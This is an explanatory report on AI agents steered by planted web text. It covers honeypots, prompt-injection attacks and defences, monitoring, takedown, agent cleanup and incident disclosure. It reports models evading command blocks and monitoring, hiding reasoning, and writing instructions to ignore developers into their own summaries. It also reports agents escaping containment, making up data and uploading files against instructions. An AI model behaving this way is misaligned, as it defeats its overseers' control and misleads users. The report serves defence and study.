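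In three months, the honeypot recorded 7,584,034 interactions. Palisade classified seven intruders that passed only the first test as potential AI agents, and one that passed both tests as a confirmed agent.

Palisade puts the rate of AI attacks at about 0.0001%, counting all eight. But it describes one intruder that followed the planted text while often taking more than ten seconds between commands, and considers that one more likely to have been a person. Counting only the confirmed case, the rate would be about one in 7.6 million interactions. This isn't a share of attackers, because a single conventional program can produce thousands of interactions. The session that Palisade presents as passing both tests averaged 1.6 seconds per response, slightly slower than the typical figure from Palisade's own tests, so the speed test doesn't separate cases very sharply.

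The honeypot can also miss agents. A model that ignores planted instructions would look like any other intruder, and models have become better at ignoring them. Palisade replies that a defender only needs a response that identifies an agent, which should be easier to get than harmful behaviour. It expects the planted text to need regular updates. An attacker could also slow an agent down to imitate a person, though this would make attacking many machines less efficient.

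Palisade hadn't yet measured how often its method wrongly flagged a person or missed an agent. Its decoys covered a tiny part of the internet, and skilled attackers may have had more valuable targets. The count is therefore reasonable evidence that at least one AI agent was attacking servers at the time, but a poor estimate of how many there were, let alone how many there are now.

### Whether to write to someone else's agent

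Palisade's traps affected only visitors that had broken into its decoy, whereas the Swarmchasers put their text on a public page and invited agents that had done nothing to them. Eicher and colleagues discuss what to consider before interacting with rogue agents, and their own experiment raises most of the difficult questions about doing so.

The best argument for contacting the agents is that doing so may identify an operator who can stop them. A website owner who sees thousands of strange requests may know only which cloud company they came from, and that company may have millions of customers. An agent might be able to name its operator or describe its task, and the owner could then check the answer. In this case the benefit was modest, because the researchers had connected the agents to Tencent before the published exchange. The conversations did give them some idea of what the agents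 had been told about their situation, which they couldn't have learned from traffic records alone.

However, the method depends on the same weakness as an attack. The researchers planted text for agents to act on, misled the agents about who ran the service, and obtained information about their tasks without the operator's permission. The researchers did ask the agent to leave out secrets, and according to Antipov they later admitted the deception and closed the service. These precautions limited the harm from this experiment, but a criminal could plant text in the same way, and agents may act on that too.

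Contact with the researchers can also change what an agent does. FintecDaily reports that one agent asked the mailbox for data about a park, waited 45 minutes without a reply and then found the data another way. The agent in the published exchange used the researchers' figure to check its own answer before declaring its task complete. If Tencent was measuring how well models could browse on their own, outside help would have made the result less reliable. The researchers also gave an agent information from a service that had been trying to keep such agents out, although it was only the number of entrances to a tourist attraction.

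The hidden text could also have reached AI assistants it wasn't meant for. If someone had asked an ordinary assistant to summarise the preliminary report, it would have received the same invitation as Tencent's agents, and by writing to the mailbox it could have disclosed its user's request to strangers. There is no report that this happened, but the risk would be a reason to limit such an invitation to questions about the task and to remove it as soon as possible. With a visible notice, human readers would at least have known what their assistants might do, though hoax messages would also have been more likely.

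## How well the available methods detect steering

The Swarmchasers found Tencent's agents partly by luck, because one of them was already monitoring the right service. Anyone who wants to detect steering more reliably has four places to look:

| Where to look | What there is to see | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The page, before an agent reads it | Text, code, links and images | Anyone who can open the page |
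| The text as it enters the model | Exactly what the model receives, next to the user's request | The agent's maker and the company that runs the model |
| The agent's actions | Tool requests, payments, messages and sometimes the model's written reasoning | The agent's maker and owner, and the company that runs the model |
| Many agents or sites together | Repeated wording, shared timing, similar behaviour | Model companies, cloud companies and large platforms, or anyone if the records are public |

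### Scanning pages in advance

A scanner that finds planted text before any agent reads it can protect every agent at once, but the rarity of such text makes this difficult. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of these pages and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Over the whole collection, it would correctly flag about 9,600 pages (99% of 9,676) and wrongly flag about 1.2 million (0.1% of nearly 1.2 billion), so a reviewer would have to check about 125 false alarms for every correct one. Raising the catch rate would barely help, since the detector misses only about a hundred pages. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 8 per million.

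Khodayari and colleagues ran a keyword search that flagged 20,350 pages, of which 9,676 remained after review, so nearly half the alarms were real. That is about nine false alarms per million pages, though the header matches were not checked, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. Because the search looked only for exact phrases, it missed an unknown number of instructions worded differently.

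The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the detector runs. Keane classified about 10% of items on Moltbook as injections. If that is right, about 99% of the same hypothetical detector's alarms there would be real. A detector's results on a test set full of attacks are therefore a poor guide to its performance on the open web.

A detector raises fewer false alarms if it checks the pages an agent has read only when the agent is about to do something risky, such as pay, send a file or run a program. Suppose such an action follows 1% of harmless pages and every page with planted instructions. Out of a million pages, the detector would check about 10,000 harmless ones and raise ten false alarms instead of a thousand. It would still catch nearly all of the eight pages with planted instructions, so about 44% of its alarms would be correct.

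The assumption about planted pages is generous, because most planted text on the open web asks for something harmless, such as random numbers. If only two of the eight planted pages led to a risky action, about one alarm in six would be real. The detector would never check the other six pages, but they would have done little harm. Waiting for a risky action before checking helps only because planted pages lead to risky actions more often than harmless pages do. For an agent that only shops, nearly every page comes before a payment, so waiting gains almost nothing.

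A scan also checks a page at only one moment, so it can miss a later switch like AIR's or a short-lived title like the one on Cline's GitHub page. No scanner could sensibly flag text that contains no instructions, such as the wage figures on the German wiki.

### Filters at the model's input

A filter is a program, often a small separate model, that reads incoming text and blocks or marks anything resembling a planted instruction. It runs after the agent has fetched the page, so it reads the same version as the agent, including text behind a login or text changed a minute earlier. It can also compare the text with the user's request, which an outside scanner doesn't have access to.

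False alarms remain a nuisance. A filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise one false alarm every five days for an agent that reads 200 pages a day. One person could tolerate that, but a company running 10,000 such agents would get 2,000 false alarms a day.

Google used classifiers of this kind as one of several layers around its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. Other layers removed suspicious links from the model's output and asked the user to confirm certain actions. Removing links can block one route for stolen data even when the attacker's planted text is worded innocently enough to get past a classifier.

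The main weakness of filters is that an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through. Developers had tested many defences only on fixed sets of attacks, often written before the defence existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's refusals), using attacks designed for each defence. The defences included input filters, special training and prompts that restate the model's task. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time against the new attacks. Human attackers did better still, getting past every defence they faced in a competition with more than 500 participants.

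These conditions favoured the attacker, who could try repeatedly and learn from each result. Someone who posts a comment on a forum usually gets no feedback, but if the target is a commercial agent, they can buy the same product, practise on it in private and post only the version that worked. The results therefore apply most directly to widely sold agents, and less to an agent that a company has built for its own use with a filter outsiders can't test.

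*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests Gemini with attacks that adapt. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks "do little to inform us" of how vulnerable a system is. Google's automated attackers improve their text over many rounds. The finished text must then extract a user's private information from conversations the attacker has never seen, which is harder than getting a model to misbehave at all.

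Results since October 2025 suggest that safeguards can help a great deal even when the attacker adapts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report published with the model) says that an adaptive attacker hijacked the model's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic was testing its own model and safeguards. It also tested the safeguards together, so the results don't show how much a filter would achieve by itself.

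### How well models resist planted instructions

A model can also resist planted instructions without a filter, by treating them as text with no authority and continuing its task. Companies now train models to do this, and the 2026 system cards report large improvements.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, gives a figure of 0.21% for the newer model. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the agency Digital Applied (2026) cites 0.41% on coding tasks from the June card, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

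The tests differed in how much freedom they gave the attacker:

| Model | Test | Could the attacker adapt to the model? | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser tasks | Yes | Rate per attempt | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding tasks | Yes | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Not stated | Rate per attempt | 0.21% |
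| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | No, the attacks were fixed | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |

The two figures for Astra differ partly because the 8.5% is the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The source of the attacks probably matters too. OpenAI trained Astra to resist an automated attacker, so the GPT-Red score partly measures how well it resists a familiar kind of attack. The Gray Swan attacks came from competitions held outside the company in the first months of 2026. They predate Astra's release, so a determined attacker who could study Astra itself might do better than 8.5%. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark was 27.0%.

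Claude Opus 5 seems stronger by this measure: The Decoder reported 2.0% in fifteen attempts from another Gray Swan test. But the two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so the comparison is only rough. Google is missing from the table. According to VentureBeat, its Gemini 3 card gave no figure for prompt injection. The scores in the table are already a little old, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models, which are covered in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

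A low rate per attempt can still become a high one if the attacker keeps trying. If every attempt against Astra had a separate 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.0021)ⁿ

This comes to about 19% after 100 attempts, 50% after 330 and 88% after 1,000.

In practice the rate grows more slowly, because attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported measurements for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached 86% after ten, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attacks evidently succeeded early in some scenarios and failed on every attempt in others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

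Public content also gives an attacker many attempts at once, because thousands of agents may read the same comment. If 1,000 agents like Astra read a comment that worked 0.21% of the time, about two would obey it on average, whether or not their failures were independent. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to steer only some agents and doesn't care which.

These percentages are useful mainly for comparing a model with its predecessor on the same test. They are not the probability that an agent gets hijacked in ordinary use, because most pages contain no planted text, whereas an attacker in a laboratory can make an agent read such text every time.

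OpenAI also ran a test directly relevant to the German wiki. It gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board that already contained instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of trials and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra engaged with it in 27% of trials and never followed the instructions, even though OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour.

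That is a large improvement, but an agent that refuses to post a password on a message board may still copy a wage figure from the board.

### Designs that keep strangers' text from choosing actions

Another approach is to assume that some planted text will get through and to build the agent so that the text can't determine what happens next. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

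CaMeL divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other reads web pages and emails and extracts the pieces the program asks for, such as a date or a name, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks that record against rules written in advance. A rule might allow the agent to email a document only to people who already have access to it.

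For the shopping agent, the first model would plan to search for kettles, read the reviews, pick a kettle under £40 and buy it. A planted review couldn't make the agent send the user's address to a stranger, because the program has no such step and the model that reads reviews can't add one. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the review as malicious, so rewording the review wouldn't get round it.

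Agents protected by CaMeL complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs involving email, banking, travel and office chat, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while the same kind of agent without the protection completed 84%. That loss seems acceptable for a bank's payment agent, though perhaps not for someone who uses an agent mainly to compare holiday flats.

The guarantee also doesn't stop the planted review from persuading the second model that the rival kettle is the best one, in which case the program would buy it. A rule could require the user's approval whenever a product's name comes from a stranger's text, but every product name on a shopping site comes from such text. The user would therefore have to approve every purchase and might soon stop reading the requests.

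Agents that return to a page for instructions are a harder case. A user who lets an agent join Moltbook has in effect asked it to do whatever the site's instruction page says. The first model can't plan those steps without reading the page, and reading it removes the separation. Somebody would have to list the permitted actions beforehand, such as only reading and posting on Moltbook. Whoever controls the page could then still choose what the agent posts, but couldn't send the agent to the user's bank.

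### Watching what the agent does

Most agents in use aren't built like CaMeL, so the next chance to catch steering is when the agent acts. The agent's developer can check each tool request before carrying it out, whatever wording led to it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an Auto-review feature that uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the agent's restricted workspace and block those it classifies as unsafe.

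Blocking a command helps only if the agent doesn't then try to get around the block. When OpenAI tested this, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command, while Astra never did. Astra had not been trained on this test, which OpenAI wrote after the model's training had finished.

With Astra, OpenAI also began monitoring all outside use of the model that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Inside the company, a similar system alerts staff who can stop a job. Monitoring on this scale could catch a steered agent while its owner is asleep, but it is much better at detecting a problem than at identifying its cause.

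Agents make bad decisions without any attacker, which is the main reason for this. OpenAI put its models to work in realistic office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. These were the rates of two kinds of harmful outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told when to ask for approval | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, told when to ask for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
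| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are far higher than in normal work. An unauthorised payment looks much the same to a monitor whether the agent misread its user or obeyed a comment on Reddit. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to review the pages the agent read, which is possible only if somebody kept copies.

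Monitors also miss actions that look normal. The $3 licence fee that Zscaler found on a fake documentation site was an ordinary purchase for a coding agent, and buying a rival's £38 kettle wouldn't look unusual either. The person or program checking the payment would need to know that a better choice was available and that something on the page had steered the agent away from it.

Asking the user to approve an action is only as reliable as the user's attention and the software that handles the request. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another browser extension could imitate the user's click and start one of the assistant's built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. The attack required no planted text on a web page, so a filter that looks for such text would not have detected it.

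A model's written reasoning can help explain its actions. When OpenAI examined a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning on very hard hacking tasks, 43% of runs included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases. A monitor with access only to commands would have missed most of this, because thoughts about other agents don't appear in a network log.

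Written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable source. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Those tests don't show that planted text on a web page could get it to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. But finding few suspicious thoughts in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can keep such thoughts out.

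### Patterns across many agents

Older research on botnets mostly looked at behaviour too, since traffic to Twitter is normal on almost any network. In *Towards Detection of Botnet Communication through Social Media by Monitoring User Activity* (2011), Burghouwt, Spruit and Sips compared a computer's network traffic with its user's mouse clicks and keystrokes. Their detector treated a request to Twitter as suspicious if the user hadn't just clicked or typed anything. It worked in real time on a test botnet that received its commands through Twitter. The detector that Kartaltepe and colleagues ran on the "upd4t3" bot also relied partly on the absence of recent user input.

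The absence of clicking or typing is almost useless as a clue for AI agents, because they normally work without either. Regular timing is also much less useful than it was, because OpenClaw's heartbeat produces it by default.

An unfamiliar address is still a useful signal when the commands come from an attacker's own server, as in the HiddenLayer and Agent Commander demonstrations. Radunović and Veinović observe that malware authors moved to social media partly because defenders got better at detecting such servers. If attackers who target AI agents do the same, this signal will become less useful.

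The most promising idea from the older work is to compare the behavior of many machines. Gu, Zhang and Lee (2008) built a detector, BotSniffer, that relies on bots under one operator tending to respond to the same order in similar ways at about the same time. A single computer could be sending spam for many reasons, but if twenty start within the same minute, one operator probably controls them all. BotSniffer was designed for botnets with a central server, but the reasoning doesn't depend on where the orders come from or how the operator words them.

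Suppose 300 agents with unrelated owners read the same software guide, and 40 of them then upload files to one address. If agents that read other guides on the subject do nothing similar, the guide is the most likely cause, even if every sentence in it looks harmless. The company that runs the model is best placed to notice, because it may process the requests of all 300. But it would have to compare many customers' private work, and some would object.

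This method has its own false alarms, since a popular new guide may send thousands of agents to download the same harmless package within an hour. It also fails against an attack on a single target, such as the one on Cline's issue-sorting agent, because there are no other affected agents to compare. An attacker who reaches many agents could evade it by giving them different instructions or by targeting them a few days apart.

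Outsiders can look for patterns only where agents leave public traces, as the agents did on the German wiki. The same edits spread over a busy forum would have been much harder to tell apart from other users' edits.

Slow attacks are probably the hardest to detect at any of these points. Chu describes an agent that finds a document in a routine search, and the document alters the agent's long-term memory. Weeks later, the altered memory changes what the agent does in an unrelated task. Nothing looks unusual on either occasion, and a company could trace the changed behavior to the document only if it had recorded which page each memory came from.

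Researchers have done little work on such cases. Chu sorted the published attacks and defences by the part of the system they concern and by how long they take to work, which gave 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and three of those had documented attacks. Chu did the sorting alone and left out most of what companies do in private, so some gaps may be smaller than they look.

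## What takedown can remove and what it leaves behind

Someone who finds a page that is steering agents will probably want it deleted. A moderator may be able to do that in seconds, but the page's author can write another, an agent may have saved what it read, and a stolen password still works after the page has gone. No one person controls everything involved:

| What someone removes or stops | Who can do it | What survives |
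|---|---|---|
| The post or comment | Its author, a moderator or the platform | The author's account, copies elsewhere, anything agents saved |
| The account | The platform | The author, who can open another account |
| The site or server | The hosting company, or the company that registered the address | Links to the old address, which someone else may later acquire |
| The add-on | The marketplace | Copies that people have already installed |
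| The agent's stored instructions | The agent's owner, or the company that hosts it | The page, stolen credentials and any software the agent installed |
| The agent's credentials | The owner and the services that issued them | The planted instructions and any data already copied |
| The agent itself | The owner, the company that runs the model or the cloud company | The page, which can steer other agents |

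Takedown usually means removing the post, account, site or add-on. Whatever remains has to be repaired, which an outsider who reports a malicious page can't do.

### How platforms respond to reports

Twitter closed the "upd4t3" account within minutes of confirming what it was. The best evidence on removal, which also comes from conventional malware, suggests that such speed is unusual. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), Yao, Fuller and colleagues reported on 10,000 malware samples. They drew 3,000 at random from VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files, with 1,000 for each year from 2020 to 2022. The security company Netskope supplied the other 7,000, which it suspected of misusing popular web services.

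The researchers built a tool that explored many possible paths through each program and traced what the program did with anything it fetched. This let them exclude malware that opened a well-known site only to check the internet connection. The remaining 893 samples used 29 services for purposes such as fetching orders, downloading more malware or finding the address of a control server. In the random part of the collection, the number that relied entirely on such services rose from 53 per 1,000 in 2020 to 173 per 1,000 in 2022.

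When the researchers checked, 430 of the 893 samples still had working material online. On average, the malware first appeared on VirusTotal 253 days after the post or file it used was created. That average excludes anything a platform had already caught and deleted, so the typical delay is probably shorter.

The researchers then reported 129 posts, files and accounts to the companies hosting them. Five services received most of the reports:

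| Service | Reported | Removed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 42 | 11 | 138 days |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 103 days |
| Discord | 21 | 17 | 2 days |
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 1 day |
| Dropbox | 10 | 10 | 11 days |

By the time the paper appeared, 65 of the 129 items were gone. Google and GitHub had removed 12 of 69, while the other services had removed 53 of 60 within two weeks (88%, which the paper misprints as 83%). Georgia Tech (2023) later gave a removal rate of 79.8%, which matches 103 of the 129. If that figure covers the same items, at least 31 of the later removals must have been at Google or GitHub, since only seven items remained elsewhere. Those two companies eventually acted on many of the reports, but a delay of several months leaves a botnet plenty of time to operate.

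Yao and colleagues recommend that platforms stay in touch with the people who report abuse. Google's reporting form gave the researchers no way to attach their evidence. That may have slowed Google down, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Pastebin also offered only one-way reporting and removed everything in about a day. GitHub corresponded with the researchers and still took more than three months.

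A platform can also remove more malicious content if it looks beyond the reported item. One malicious Pastebin post led the researchers to 46 others by the same user. One of those pointed to a second user, and Pastebin eventually removed 76 additional posts. Attackers also move their content. In four malware families, the researchers found the same material reappearing under a new account name, and two of the four had switched services, for example from GitHub to Discord. Neither GitHub nor Discord could have followed that move alone, so the researchers want platforms to share information about what they remove.

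Platforms may find reports about AI agents harder to act on than reports about malware. Yao and colleagues could show a platform the malware that fetched a particular file. Someone who reports a suspicious comment may have only the comment and an agent that obeys it inconsistently.

### Orders that no host can delete

A blockchain is a public record copied across many computers, and a smart contract is a small program stored in it. No hosting company can delete a contract. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, October 2025) reports that a North Korean group had been storing malicious code in smart contracts since February 2025. The group's members pose as recruiters and persuade software developers to run a file as part of a fake job interview. The file then retrieves the next stage of the malware from the blockchain.

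Malware can read a contract without paying a fee or leaving a transaction in the public record. Only the contract's owner can change its contents, and doing so is cheap. The North Korean group updated one contract more than 20 times in four months, at an average cost of $1.37 per update. *New Group on the Block* (Magee, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that has used the same technique through hacked WordPress sites.

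However, both groups' malware read the blockchain through companies that provide access to its data, and those companies can monitor the requests, block them or suspend the customer. Kojusner and colleagues contacted the companies that the North Korean group was using. Some acted quickly, but several never responded. The malware queried more than one company at once, so a single refusal wouldn't have stopped it. The attackers could have avoided these companies by running their own full copy of the blockchain, but that takes a lot of storage and time and leaves traces that investigators can follow.

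Researchers can get a warning label attached to a contract on the sites where people look up blockchain records, but the label does not affect the malware. Kojusner and colleagues therefore mostly advise the companies whose staff might be victims. These companies can block dangerous downloads and known malicious addresses on their own machines.

Both groups used conventional malware, not an AI agent taking orders from a blockchain. An agent would need a website or service to read the blockchain, so its owner could block access by limiting the sites it can visit. That is more work than one deletion by a host, because every owner has to do it separately.

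### Cleaning an agent

An agent that has read an ordinary web page may keep following its instructions after the page is deleted. If the agent saved only the page's address, it will find nothing when it returns, unless someone has posted there again. If it copied the instruction into its memory or settings, it no longer needs the page. In Rehberger's Agent Commander demonstrations on Embrace The Red, OpenClaw kept the instruction in the task list for its heartbeat, and NanoClaw kept it as a scheduled task. In both cases the instruction was to contact Rehberger's server, so deleting the original email or web page would not have stopped the agents from doing so.

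Rehberger also thinks repetition makes planted steps look normal to an agent, as though its user wanted them. If so, an old infection may be harder to clean than a new one, because weeks of the agent's own notes will describe the unwanted task as routine. A search for the attacker's original sentence could miss all those notes.

An agent's own summaries are another place to check, because stored text sometimes causes trouble without any attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had added its own instructions to the summaries it used to keep track of its work, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company found 27 affected summaries.

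Rehberger advises owners to have a switch that disables an agent immediately, credentials that they can replace quickly (ideally automatically), and software that reports changes to settings files and skills. He also recommends keeping records of what an agent read and how it reasoned, since without them it is very hard to work out why it did something. From this advice and the cases so far, a sensible order for cleaning an agent would be:

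1. **Stop the agent.** While it runs, it can copy the planted text from its memory back into a file that the owner has just repaired.
2. **Copy its files and records.** They may be the only evidence of which page caused the problem and when.
3. **Restore its settings, skills and scheduled tasks** from a version saved before that date.
4. **Clear its memory**, or at least everything added since that date.
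5. **Replace every credential it could reach**, using a different machine, and check that the old ones have stopped working.
6. **Look for software it installed**, which will run whether or not the agent does.

The check in step five matters because Cline's maintainers replaced their credentials but left the important one working. Clearing the memory also deletes the useful things the agent has learned about its owner's work. An owner who can't tell when the planted text arrived has to choose between losing all of that and keeping the harmful text.

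Most of these steps work only if the owner can see the agent's files. Someone who uses an agent through a company's website may be able to delete saved memories but depends on the company for the rest. Rehberger runs OpenClaw on a separate machine with its own accounts and inboxes, which leaves much less to repair if someone hijacks it.

Someone who finds a harmful page can't clean other people's agents but can warn the company that makes those agents. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March to reward reports of safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws. These include cases where an attacker's text hijacks an agent, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. A company that receives such a report could protect all its customers' agents at once.

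### Finding whoever runs the agent

A site owner flooded with unwanted visits from agents needs to reach whoever can stop them, but may know only which cloud company the visits came from. On the German wiki, most came from Microsoft's Azure. The wiki's moderator couldn't match an IP address and a time to a customer, though Microsoft presumably could have.

The moderator could have complained to Microsoft and waited, or blocked every Azure address. Such a broad block would shut out legitimate services on a busy site, but it would have disrupted almost nothing on a wiki with two edits a year. Closing the wiki to new edits would have done as little harm, if the moderator had the access to do that. Either measure would probably have worked better than deleting pages one at a time. However, an Azure block might not have stopped all the agents' edits, because they may have used anonymity tools,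 according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026).

Some of the agents' usernames mentioned OpenAI, but the Tencent agents that labelled themselves "claude" show how misleading a label can be.

### Agents that identify themselves

Websites would have to guess less about their visitors if agents identified themselves reliably. Programs that fetch web pages already send a short text naming themselves, but any program can send any name. Under stronger proposals, such as Web Bot Auth, the operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a second key that lets anyone check the signature. A site could then confirm that a visitor belonged to a particular company, limit what that company's agents may do, and send complaints directly to the company without involving the cloud provider.

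Malicious operators can evade this scheme by leaving out the signature or registering a key under a name that can't be traced to them. A site could let unsigned programs read but not post, though it would first have to recognise them as programs, and the agents that people most want to exclude will try to look human.

The objection is right about criminals' own bots, but most of the cases described here involve other agents. Comet, the Cline issue-sorter and the OpenClaw assistants belonged to people who had nothing to hide, and OpenAI and Tencent were running tests. Operators like these have good reason to sign. If OpenAI's agents had carried a signature in May, the wiki's moderator could have written to the company in early June, before most of the edits.

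It is less clear whether the agents' requests would have carried a signature. OpenAI hadn't meant its agents to write to the internet at all, so their edits might have bypassed whatever normally added it. To be reliable here, signing would have to happen at a point that all of an agent's traffic must pass through and that the agent can't alter.

A signature also identifies who sent a request, but not why. A hijacked agent would sign a fraudulent order just as it signs a legitimate one. Identifying agents helps hostile sites too, because they can more easily show planted text only to agents. Signatures therefore seem useful mainly for complaints and investigations, and would do little to stop planted text from working.

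### Duties to remove content and report incidents

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, including small ones, to give people a way to report illegal content. The service must consider each report carefully and tell the sender its decision. If a report makes clear that content is illegal and the service doesn't act promptly, the service can lose its protection from liability. It has no general duty to search its users' posts for illegal material.

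This procedure fits some planted instructions better than others. A comment designed to steal a login code is probably illegal, since it is part of breaking into an account. Hidden text meant to make AI systems recommend a certain kettle may break consumer law, but a moderator would struggle to decide. A list of wage statistics is legal. The Act also places its duties on the host. On the German wiki, the host was already deleting the posts, but the moderator had no way to make the agents' operator stop.

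The operator's duties come from other rules. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when they become aware of the incident. These rules have applied since August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

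The Next Web points out that an old wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly. Even if it fit one, the company would report to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, so the wiki's moderator might never have heard about it.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, the month the agents began posting on the wiki. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and a California law on frontier AI, and lists investigations of serious incidents among the material for the company's risk assessments. OpenAI didn't treat the wiki as a serious incident. In the September statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, it said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and normally described such behaviour in research publications, but it handled the attack on Hugging Face through its security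 procedures.

In the same statement, on 5 September, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment within weeks. It kept the promise. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared eleven days later, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. Any employee can now flag a possible case, which the safety and alignment teams then place on one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
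|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed target |

Fried and Sabin report that the slowest track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. The wiki case would probably have been on it. These cases take longer to investigate, and publishing early can expose a victim to further attacks, but they are also the cases that outsiders most need to know about. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, and in early September it was still notifying outsiders whom its models had affected in less serious ways. An employee who thinks the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders, but outsiders can't, because the framework is voluntary.

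Three of the six reports involved agents using public websites. In one, models twice uploaded material to public file-hosting services without asking the user. In another, agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services so the others could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files. In the third, a model searched public GitHub projects for exposed access keys, and made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. OpenAI says the reports cover behaviour it observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. The company may have taken months to notice, in which case a target of six business days is a poor guide to how long the public will wait.

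### What officials have asked

On 9 September, a week before the framework appeared, Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a letter with seven questions and asked for answers by 24 September. He requested lists of every incident in which the company's agents escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and of every website and other channel they used to coordinate. He also asked how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts over several weeks, and when it learned that its agents might have used other sites. His other questions concerned limits on what outside investigators could see, the decision to release GPT-6 Astra although it is harder to monitor, and the role of the board's safety committee.

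OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly. The six reports of 16 September answer a small part of the first question by describing some incidents that the company had not disclosed before, but they don't provide either list. A full list of websites would be the most useful answer for cleanup, because volunteers have had to find the agents' pages by searching for odd phrases.

Other officials have focused on Hugging Face. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped test environments and attacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI separately (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*), and Connecticut's attorney general also sought answers (Roman, 2026, *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue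 AI agents*).

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, chairman Josh Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that victims could already try claims for negligence or defective products, but that criminal laws usually require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He suggested strict liability, under which a company pays for damage whether or not it was careless, for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would not cover a vandalised wiki.

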